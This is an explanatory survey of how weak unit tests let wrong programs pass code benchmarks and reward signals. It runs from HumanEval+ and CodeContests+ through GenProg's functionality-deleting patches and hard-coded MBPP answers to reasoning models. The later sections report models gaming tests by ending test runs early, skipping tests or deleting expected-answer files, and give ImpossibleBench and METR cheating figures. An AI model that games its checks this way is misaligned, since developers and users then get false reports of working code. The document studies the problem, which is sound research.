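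The result, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, up from 9.6 by the team's count. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team also wrote conditions that an input must satisfy, so that a program would not fail for mishandling an input it should never receive.

In one of their examples, a function must return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which does not preserve the order. It happened to pass all the original tests. One of the new tests uses the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs, and the function returns the elements in the wrong order.

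| Model | HumanEval, one program (%) | HumanEval+, one program (%) | HumanEval, pass@100 (%) | HumanEval+, pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 94.0 | 91.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | 24.4 | 20.7 | 66.8 | 55.8 |

The first two columns use the program the model writes when it always takes the most likely token. GPT-4 lost 12.2 points, or 20 problems. The largest drops given in the abstract, 19.3% to 28.9% depending on the number of samples, are relative to the original score, not percentage points.

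With 100 samples, ChatGPT's score fell by only 2.9 points, while the small CodeGen model's fell by 11.0. This is consistent with the calculation for unsolvable problems. A wrong program that passes inflates pass@100 only if none of the other 99 programs is correct. ChatGPT had usually written a correct program too, but the weaker model's only passing program was often a wrong one.

About 16% of the problems that CodeGen seemed to solve within 100 samples no longer counted as solved under the new tests, compared with the 30% false positive rate that Li and colleagues found by hand. But HumanEval+ counts a problem as solved if any of the programs passes, while the hand audit counted it as a false positive if the single program examined was wrong. The new tests may also miss errors that someone reading the code carefully would notice.

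The evidence that HumanEval overstated scores is much stronger than the evidence that it ranked ChatGPT and two CodeLlama models wrongly. Liu, Xia and colleagues stress that weak tests can put models in the wrong order. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval and beat it on HumanEval+. But WizardCoder-CodeLlama's lead was two problems and Phind-CodeLlama's was six, and a score of about 65% on 164 problems has a standard error of about six problems. At pass@1 with random sampling, the ranking of the three models did not change. Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests (71.6% against 69.4%), and WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind on both test sets. At pass@100, WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from half a point ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval to 2.2 points behind on HumanEval+.

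A few well-chosen tests catch nearly as many wrong programs as hundreds do. The team reduced HumanEval+ to 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the smaller set. When they chose tests only to reach every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, hardly below its original 88.4%, because a test can run every line of a program without revealing what is wrong with it. When they chose tests that had caught wrong programs from other models, GPT-4 scored 78.7%.

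EvalPlus treats the reference solutions as correct, so its team had to check them too, and found defects in 18 of the 164. One date-checking solution lacks a pair of brackets, so it rejects the 31st of every month. No original test covered 31 December. If EvalPlus had relied on this solution, its new tests would have failed correct programs for accepting that date.

### Generated tests as a reward

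For training, the shortage of tests is a larger problem than for evaluation, since a training set needs thousands of problems. Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, generated the tests automatically. Working at Huawei, they built a dataset of problem descriptions, function signatures and unit tests, and used it for reinforcement learning. A program that doesn't compile receives −10. Any other receives

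$$R = \lambda \left(\frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{all tests}}\right)^{\eta}$$

minus a KL penalty like PPOCoder's. The constant *λ* sets the scale, and *η* determines how much the first few passed tests are worth. Gorinski and colleagues typically wanted the first pass to count for more than all the later ones together. With *η* = 0.5, for example, passing one of three tests earns 58% of the full reward.

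Gorinski and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.9% over the original model, and up to 4.3% over models trained with standard PPO or CodeRL. Their approach assumes that a subset of the possible tests is enough to judge a program, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In their own example, a Fibonacci function is tested on inputs 0, 8 and 12. One program returns 0 when the input equals 0, and another returns 0 when the input is 0 or less. Both get the full reward, although the first never reaches an answer for negative inputs.

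Gorinski and colleagues hoped that their critic, trained alongside the model on many such programs, would learn to prefer the more robust version, though they call this ability hypothetical. They also tried CodeRL's approach, in which a critic trained on whole programs scores individual tokens, and found that it often made training worse. Their final critic gives one score for the whole program.

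### Tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests reduces false positives, but a new test can itself be wrong and reject a correct program, which is a false negative. The AlphaCode team faced this trade-off on problems with several correct outputs, about a quarter of their validation set. Their judging script accepted only the output that most human solutions printed, so it failed some correct programs. They considered accepting any output that some human solution had printed, but this let through many more wrong programs.

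Invalid inputs are the other main cause. Suppose a mutation puts a capital letter into an input for "Backspace", a problem whose strings may contain only lowercase letters. Most solutions compare characters and print NO, so 30 of them might agree and the input would become a test. A correct solution that keeps a table of the 26 lowercase letters could crash on that test.

In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), mostly at ByteDance, measured how often the generated tests in CodeContests break the rules of their problems. They had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input obeys the stated rules. Only 0.79 million of the 1.18 million tests passed, or 67.1%. *CodeHacker* (2026) later found a similar share, 71%.

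Wang and colleagues then ran 1.72 million human submissions, whose real verdicts they knew, on the tests for 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct submissions. They attribute this to invalid inputs and the lack of checkers, programs that recognise any acceptable output. Checking that 30 solutions agree does not catch an invalid input if all 30 print the same meaningless output for it.

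Li and colleagues' audit could not have found this, because they only looked at programs that had passed. A problem whose tests reject nearly every correct program rarely appears among the solved ones.

In reinforcement learning, the damage depends on how many correct programs a test rejects. Wang and colleagues' training method gives each program a reward of +1 for passing and −1 for failing. Like GRPO, it then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

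| Programs the tests accept | Weight of an accepted program | Weight of a rejected program |
|---|---|---|
| All eight correct ones | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One of the correct ones | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| None | – | 0 |

If the tests accept none of the eight correct programs, the model learns nothing from the problem. If they accept one, training makes the other seven less likely, exactly as it does the eight wrong programs. The model still learns a correct solution, but possibly one that passed only because it happened to handle an invalid input in the expected way.

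A false positive can do more damage under the same formula. If all 16 programs are wrong and one passes, that program gets the +3.87. Such lone passes are most likely on hard problems, where the audit suggests they are often wrong. Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM is less sensitive to false negatives because it trains only on passing programs. A correct program that fails is left out of the training set, but training does not push the model away from it.

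To improve the tests, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a program for each problem that generates inputs of any size, including special cases meant to expose likely mistakes. The validator checks each input and sends errors back for correction. Generating inputs with a program allows tests that no model could write out directly, such as a graph with a million nodes. Even a version with a quarter as many tests as CodeContests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones on over 80% more problems than CodeContests did.

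### How far to trust a pass

Whether a passing program is likely to be correct depends on the programmer as well as the tests. Let *π* be the share of submitted programs that are correct, *a* the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and *b* the share of wrong programs that they accept. The share of passing programs that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

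*CodeHacker* found that the CodeContests tests rejected 76% to 78% of wrong programs across 2,000 problems, even after its validator had removed the invalid inputs. If tests accept 95% of correct programs and 24% of wrong ones, and half of all submissions are correct, then 80% of those that pass are correct. If only one in a hundred submissions is correct, that share falls to 4%. The 4% figure is too low for most weak models, because their wrong programs often fail immediately, while wrong human submissions tend to be near misses. Even so, the same tests give a less reliable reward to a weaker model.

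He, Choi and colleagues measured precision directly. They sampled programs from several models for 1,253 contest problems and got official verdicts by submitting the programs to Codeforces or running AtCoder's published tests. They then checked how well three sets of tests reproduced these verdicts. One set came from TACO, a larger dataset for which a language model wrote the test inputs directly. Another was their own HardTests, for which a model wrote input generators, some designed to break specific flawed solutions. Recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and a program that is too slow counts as wrong.

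| Who wrote the programs | TACO: precision / recall (%) | CodeContests: precision / recall (%) | HardTests: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| Human contestants | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

These figures are averages over four difficulty levels. For the AtCoder problems, the team had to recreate CodeContests' mutation method. The human programs come from a separate set of 800 problems.

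With the CodeContests tests, 85% of GPT-4o's passing programs were correct, but only 52% of the small Qwen model's were. On the hardest problems, the Qwen model's figure fell to 11%, and it was only 56% even with HardTests. He, Choi and colleagues attribute the gap between programmers, human or model, to speed. Exceeding the time limit caused 30% of the models' failures but only 15% of the human ones, and small tests can't detect programs that are too slow. The formula suggests another reason, that a weaker model writes fewer correct programs. On human programs, HardTests was no more precise than TACO's tests, but it rejected far fewer correct programs.

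### Do better tests train better models?

Both groups tested this with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model once with the original CodeContests tests and once with their own, and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. The better tests raised the share of correct answers from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. All three gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

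He, Choi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems, changing only the tests.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

With TACO's tests, the model's first attempts got slightly worse. But the evaluation used only 105 problems, so the two trained models differ by fewer than three problems at pass@1 and by eight at pass@10.

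In a second experiment, the same team fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of its own answers, which were all correct according to HardTests, all incorrect, or chosen at random. Pass@1 fell in every case, to 36.0% with correct answers, 34.0% with incorrect ones and 32.8% with random ones. The slight advantage of incorrect answers over a random mixture is hard to explain except by chance, which shows how noisy such results can be. Training on correct answers gave the best pass@10, at 60.0%.

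Better tests probably help training, since two independent teams found a benefit with different models and datasets. Neither team found a large effect on first attempts. One reason may be that a modern model writes many correct programs, so most of its rewards are right even when the tests are mediocre. The formula for precision suggests that weak tests harmed CodeT5 more, but its published results come from the original APPS tests.

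### Benchmarks in 2026

Researchers now mostly have language models write the tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that such tests are good at catching mistakes typical of language models but miss many human ones, such as integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried five ways of generating tests with 13 models. The best combination of method and model caught only about 60% of a set of 9,347 wrong programs. The researchers had chosen programs that failed in different ways and left out those that failed nearly every test, so the figure would be higher on an ordinary collection of mistakes.

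False negatives, where tests reject correct solutions, have become the larger worry in tests taken from real software projects. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark asks a model to fix a reported fault in an existing project and uses tests written for the project to decide whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. OpenAI had reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests therefore accounted for part of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

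OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers, five per task, identified 249 (34.1%). Some tests require implementation details that the task never mentions, and some task descriptions omit or contradict what the tests check. Tests that let incomplete solutions pass were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

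Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of those, even if they passed every sound one. Lenient tests can't fully explain this. By the agents' count, models passed at least 7.7% of all tasks despite a defect, nearly twice the share with lenient tests, and the engineers' count leaves a similar gap. So models must also have met some requirements that the task descriptions left out or misstated. They may have guessed these requirements from the surrounding code or seen the original solutions during training.

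## Programs that exploit the check instead of solving the task

Weak tests inflate a score, but there is much less evidence from this period on whether they also change what a model learns to write. *Automatic Programming* (2024), an overview of program repair and code generation, gives the example of a specification with a single test, whose input is 2 and expected output is 4. A function passes this test if it doubles its input, squares it, adds 2 to it, or returns 4 whatever the input.

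A test can let wrong functions pass even if nobody ever writes one. A search does harm when it finds such a function and keeps it. Training has a longer-lasting effect, because rewarding the wrong function makes the model more likely to write it again, perhaps for other problems too.

When Li and colleagues read passing programs by hand for AlphaCode's dataset, they showed that sampling had produced wrong programs that the tests accepted. Showing that training makes such programs more common requires different evidence. One has to compare a model before and after training and find that a larger share of its passing programs are wrong afterward. The papers on CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF don't make this comparison.

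### Program repair before language models

Automated program repair systems that relied on search exploited weak tests years before anyone used language models for repair. A repair system takes a defective program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and looks for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes every test pass. GenProg, the best-known early system, used a genetic algorithm that made random edits to the program, kept the variants that passed the most tests, and edited those again.

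GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs such as PHP and Python. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches, and those of the related systems RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch plausible if the repaired program gave the right output on every test, and correct if it removed the defect.

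| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches that only delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Of the 414 patches that GenProg reported as repairs, 304 produced wrong output on at least one test. GenProg accepted them because the scripts that ran the tests checked less than the full output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished normally. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted produced wrong output.

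PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script with the patched version of the language. A bad patch could therefore crash the script that was testing it, and GenProg counted certain crashes as passes. Only 29 of the PHP patches were plausible (the paper gives the total as 196 in one place and 167 in another).

All 110 plausible patches passed the tests, but only five were correct. Nearly all the others removed functionality. Typically, only one test used the defective feature, so deleting the feature made the failure disappear. One defect in libtiff was a faulty check against integer overflow. The patches removed the check entirely, which brought back a security hole that could let an attacker run code. Another patch left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

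Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, by deleting a statement, forcing a branch to go one way, or making a function return early. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, so it did at least as well as the three systems it imitated. Such a simple search could pass the tests without fixing the defects because the tests were weak.

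GenProg produced wrong patches because they were easy to find, not because its search was ingenious. The unrepaired program usually failed only one test, so a variant's score could improve by only one point, and nothing guided the search towards that improvement. RSRepair, which tries edits at random, reportedly found patches faster. Correct patches were also scarce among the edits that GenProg could make. A later system could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches.

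Stronger tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong, and none after they added two more tests.

The study is limited as evidence about reward hacking. Qi and colleagues judged that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to the software, not bugs, so fixing all 105 was not a sensible target. More importantly, GenProg did not learn from one defect to the next, so succeeding with a deletion in PHP did not make it more likely to try deletions in gzip. The study therefore shows that search found many wrong programs, but it provides no evidence about training.

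Tests that work well for human programmers can fail to catch bad automatically generated patches. Qi and colleagues point out that developers understand the wider program and want to produce a correct patch. A developer repairing gzip would not consider removing decompression, so nobody had written a test to catch it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes more cases seen by GenProg's developers, two of whom, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, are co-authors. In one case, the tests checked only whether a program's output was sorted, and GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. In another, a candidate program deleted the file of expected answers, so the comparison found no differences. The empty list passed because the test was too weak. Adding more tests of the same kind would not have prevented the second case, because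 deleting the answers disabled the test.

The collection's organizers used mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 as "greatest hits". The stories show that such outcomes occur across many kinds of evolutionary search, but not how often.

### A reward for compiling

A compiler is a weaker check than a set of tests, since it only checks that a program is well formed. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a compiler as the only source of reward in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, which appeared in March 2022, a few months before CodeRL. Their system, CompCoder, started from CodeGPT, a version of GPT-2 further trained on source code, and used PPO with a reward of +1 if a program compiled and −1 if it did not.

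Wang and colleagues noticed that a model rewarded for code that compiles can earn the reward without solving the task. A model asked to write a function from a description can return a string of spaces, which compiles. In code completion, where the model continues a partly written function, the existing part may already compile by itself, so almost any harmless ending will work. They write that reinforcement learning "is good at making use of this", and that the resulting code compiles but strays far from what the model would otherwise write. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

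CompCoder is good evidence that researchers knew of this danger by early 2022, but weak evidence that a model had actually exploited the check. The paper's wording suggests that the team had seen it happen, but the paper describes no training run in which it did, gives no count, and prints no example. The experiments also don't include a version without the penalty, which would have settled the matter. The team also counted whitespace-only outputs as failures and forced the model to write a minimum number of tokens. They may have added those rules after seeing such outputs or simply as a precaution.

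The compile rates rose steeply.

| Model | Completing 25 tokens: compiles (%) | Completing 25 tokens: similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 46.84 | 64.47 |
| With reinforcement learning | 76.48 | 64.71 |
| With reinforcement learning and a discriminator in training | 83.14 | 64.43 |
| Full CompCoder | 94.48 | 64.53 |

The discriminator is a small network that predicts whether a program will compile. At test time, the full system also uses it to choose among five candidates, so the last 11 points come from selecting programs rather than writing better ones. The average compile rate rose from 44.18% to 89.18% across completions of different lengths, and from 70.3% to 96.2% when the model wrote whole functions from descriptions.

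The similarity score, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the original code, hardly changed. It should have dropped if the model had begun to fill the gaps with meaningless but valid code, so the finished system probably didn't fill most of the gaps that way. But, as with PPOCoder's completions, nobody ran tests to see how many of the functions worked. The model could have learned to prefer a bland ending that compiles over an ambitious one that might not, and both measures could miss this.

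### Answers copied from the tests in the prompt

Because MBPP's prompt shows the three assertions used to judge the program, a model can pass by writing code that recognizes those inputs and returns the listed outputs. Le and colleagues remarked that this occasionally happens, and the *RLTF* paper repeats their remark. Both teams kept the format to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones, and neither reported how often models hard-coded the outputs.

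Austin and colleagues first reported that generated programs could pass the tests without solving the task, which they said happened very occasionally. One of their problems is to check whether a number is a Woodall number, meaning one of the form *n* × 2ⁿ − 1. Only one of the three test assertions contains such a number, 383. Their model wrote a program that returned true for 383 and false for everything else, which passes all three assertions but is wrong for 1, 7, 23 and every other Woodall number.

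That model had never been rewarded for passing a test. It had learned only to continue text, and the text it was given contained the answers. Hard-coding on MBPP therefore shows that the tests accept wrong programs and that sampling sometimes produces them, but it isn't evidence that training on test results makes them more likely. The MBPP results of CodeRL and RLTF aren't evidence of this either, because both models were trained on APPS and only evaluated on MBPP, so neither could have been rewarded for copying answers from its assertions.

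Austin and colleagues didn't count hard-coded programs either, but another of their measurements gives a rough upper limit on how common they were. They added more demanding tests to 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these by the original assertions but only 29 with the new tests, so about 12% of the apparent solutions failed. With so few problems, the true share could be between about 3% and 28%. That share also includes ordinary mistakes that the original assertions missed, and hard-coding is presumably a small part of it.

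Drawing many samples makes rare exploits matter more, as it does with other false positives. If one program in 200 hard-codes the answers to an MBPP problem, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 80 samples does so. Some of the gains that CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF reported at pass@80 could come from this, but nobody examined the passing programs to find out. Varied sampling makes this explanation more plausible because it produces more odd programs of every kind.

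Le and colleagues checked for a different shortcut, memorized code. They compared the lines of MBPP's programs with those in the APPS training set, leaving out very common lines. Of the 974 MBPP programs, 514 shared no lines with the training set, and 12.6% shared more than half of their lines with it. Copying from APPS therefore probably explains little of the MBPP score. They could also have counted hard-coded programs, for example by searching passing programs for the values in the assertions.

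### Does AlphaCode use the problem statement?

The AlphaCode team checked for another possible shortcut: a model might do well in contests by picking up on regularities in how people write problems, without responding to what a particular problem requires. They altered the problem statements and measured how the solve rate changed. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference, while deleting words or leaving the problem ill-defined lowered it more. They concluded that the model responded sensibly to the content, and found no sign that its success depended on a quirk in the problems' structure.

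This counts against one explanation of AlphaCode's results but doesn't address the tests. A model may read the problem statement closely and still write a program that handles only the common cases, and that program will pass weak tests, as the same team's audit showed.

AlphaCode also had little opportunity to learn an exploit, because its training never rewarded the model's own programs for passing tests. It imitated accepted submissions from human contestants, who could not see the judging tests and so had good reason to solve the whole problem. A model trained this way mostly learns to do the same. The absence of exploits in AlphaCode is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if it were rewarded for passing.

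### Why training favours the more common way to pass

The Codex paper warned that a model trained to predict the next token may write code its user did not intend, even when it could do better, and that this would get worse as models grew. Le and colleagues cited this warning and argued that training on unit tests brings a model's code closer to what the user intends. That is right to the extent that the tests express the user's intent. When a wrong program passes the tests, training reinforces it as it would a correct one.

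How strongly it does so depends on how often the model already writes that program. Consider a policy that chooses among three options for some problem. With a probability of 1% it writes a correct program, with 5% it writes an exploit that also passes, and in the remaining 94% of cases it writes something that fails. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. Each option *i* has a logit *zᵢ*, the raw score that the softmax function turns into the probability *pᵢ*. For such a policy, the gradient of the expected reward *J* is

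$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Suppose a model samples a correct program with probability 0.01 and an exploit with probability 0.05. Both pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and every other program earns 0. The expected reward is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, so the exploit's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.047 and the correct program's at 0.01 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.0094. The exploit's logit rises five times as fast because the model samples the exploit five times as often.

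As the exploit becomes more common, its logit rises even faster, so its lead grows. The table shows how this policy changes over many small steps along the exact gradient.

| All passes together (%) | Exploit (%) | Correct program (%) | Exploits per correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 47 | 2.9 | 17 |
| 90 | 88 | 1.9 | 48 |

By the time the share of programs that pass the tests has risen from 6% to 90%, the share that solve the task has risen from 1% to 1.9%. The share of correct programs grows at first as failures become less common, then shrinks as the exploit replaces correct programs too.

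Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, so the result depends partly on luck. If the model writes 16 programs for this problem, the chance that at least one is correct is only 15%. There is a 48% chance that at least one exploit passes and no correct program does, in which case the model has only exploits to learn from.

Lowering the exploit's reward somewhat does not help much. At half the reward, its logit would still rise more than twice as fast as the correct program's, at 0.023 against 0.0097. If a test catches the exploit, its reward falls to 0 and the expected reward falls to 0.01. The exploit's logit then declines slightly, at a rate of 0.0005, while the correct program's rises at 0.0099.

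The KL penalty helps against some exploits and not others. If *ρ* is the starting model and *β* the weight of the penalty, the policy that best trades reward against divergence is

$$p(W) \propto \rho(W)\, e^{\,r(W)/\beta}$$

Two programs with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so their ratio stays what it was in the starting model. In CompCoder's case this is just what one wants. A model fine-tuned on human functions almost never answers with blank space, and at this optimum blank space stays just as rare relative to ordinary code that compiles. (CompCoder's protection is somewhat looser than this, because the team updated the reference model as training went on. Further supervised training between the rounds pulled the model back towards human code.)

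In the example with three options, the penalty would hold the ratio of exploits to correct programs at five instead of letting it grow to 48. With *β* = 0.5, the policy would settle at 27% exploits and 5% correct programs. The penalty guards against exploits that the starting model hardly ever writes, but it would leave in place exploits such as hard-coding on MBPP, which a model picked up without any reward.

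A language model may make matters worse because it uses shared parameters, not a separate logit for each program, so rewarding one program also affects similar programs on other problems. Rewarding a program that overlooks one special case teaches the model little that it can reuse. But programs that return a fixed answer look much the same on every problem where they pass, so each success makes the model more likely to write another. This may be why the high false-positive rates on APPS did not lead to reports of a distinctive exploit in CodeRL or RLTF, since most of those wrong programs were probably real attempts with a mistake. The models were also weak, and each wrote a single program that was then run on hidden tests, which left few opportunities for more sophisticated exploits.

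The example shows what the policy gradient does once an exploit is more common than a correct solution. Nobody measured how often exploits were more common than correct solutions in 2022 or 2023. *Agnostics* documents a Lua experiment in which a model drifted towards constant answers for a partial reward, but that experiment dates from 2025.

### Exploits in reasoning models

By 2025, models could open files, run commands and read the tests, and developers trained them with far more reinforcement learning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe one such training run in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The model, from the same line as o1 and o3-mini, had to write code that passed unit tests. It learned to avoid the tests by ending the test run early or making the test software skip them. Both methods worked across the training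 tasks, and the model used them increasingly as training continued.

This evidence follows one model through training and shows the exploits becoming more common, which no evidence from the earlier period does. As in the amplification example, a single trick earned a reward on many different problems. The software had the same weakness as GenProg's earlier scripts for PHP and libtiff, which was that it accepted a sign that the run had ended without an error as proof that the program was correct.

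Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often finished models exploit tests. For *ImpossibleBench*, they took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the task description. No program that follows the description can pass such tests, so every pass must come from an exploit. Li and colleagues had to read programs laboriously to find exploits, which this method avoids. On a version built from SWE-bench, where the altered tests expect a slightly different value, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks.

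That figure does not measure how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where it can often pass by solving the problem. It also does not show how much of the tendency came from reinforcement learning, because the benchmark tests models only after training. Access to the tests clearly matters, since cheating fell to almost nothing when the team hid them from the models. Models could also hard-code the answers in MBPP, because the prompt displayed them.

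In AlphaCode's day, a weak test could add some percentage points to a score. Exploits have since become frequent enough to make some measurements of ability hard to interpret. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that cheated count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither number robust, and 270 hours is far longer than its set of tasks can reliably measure.
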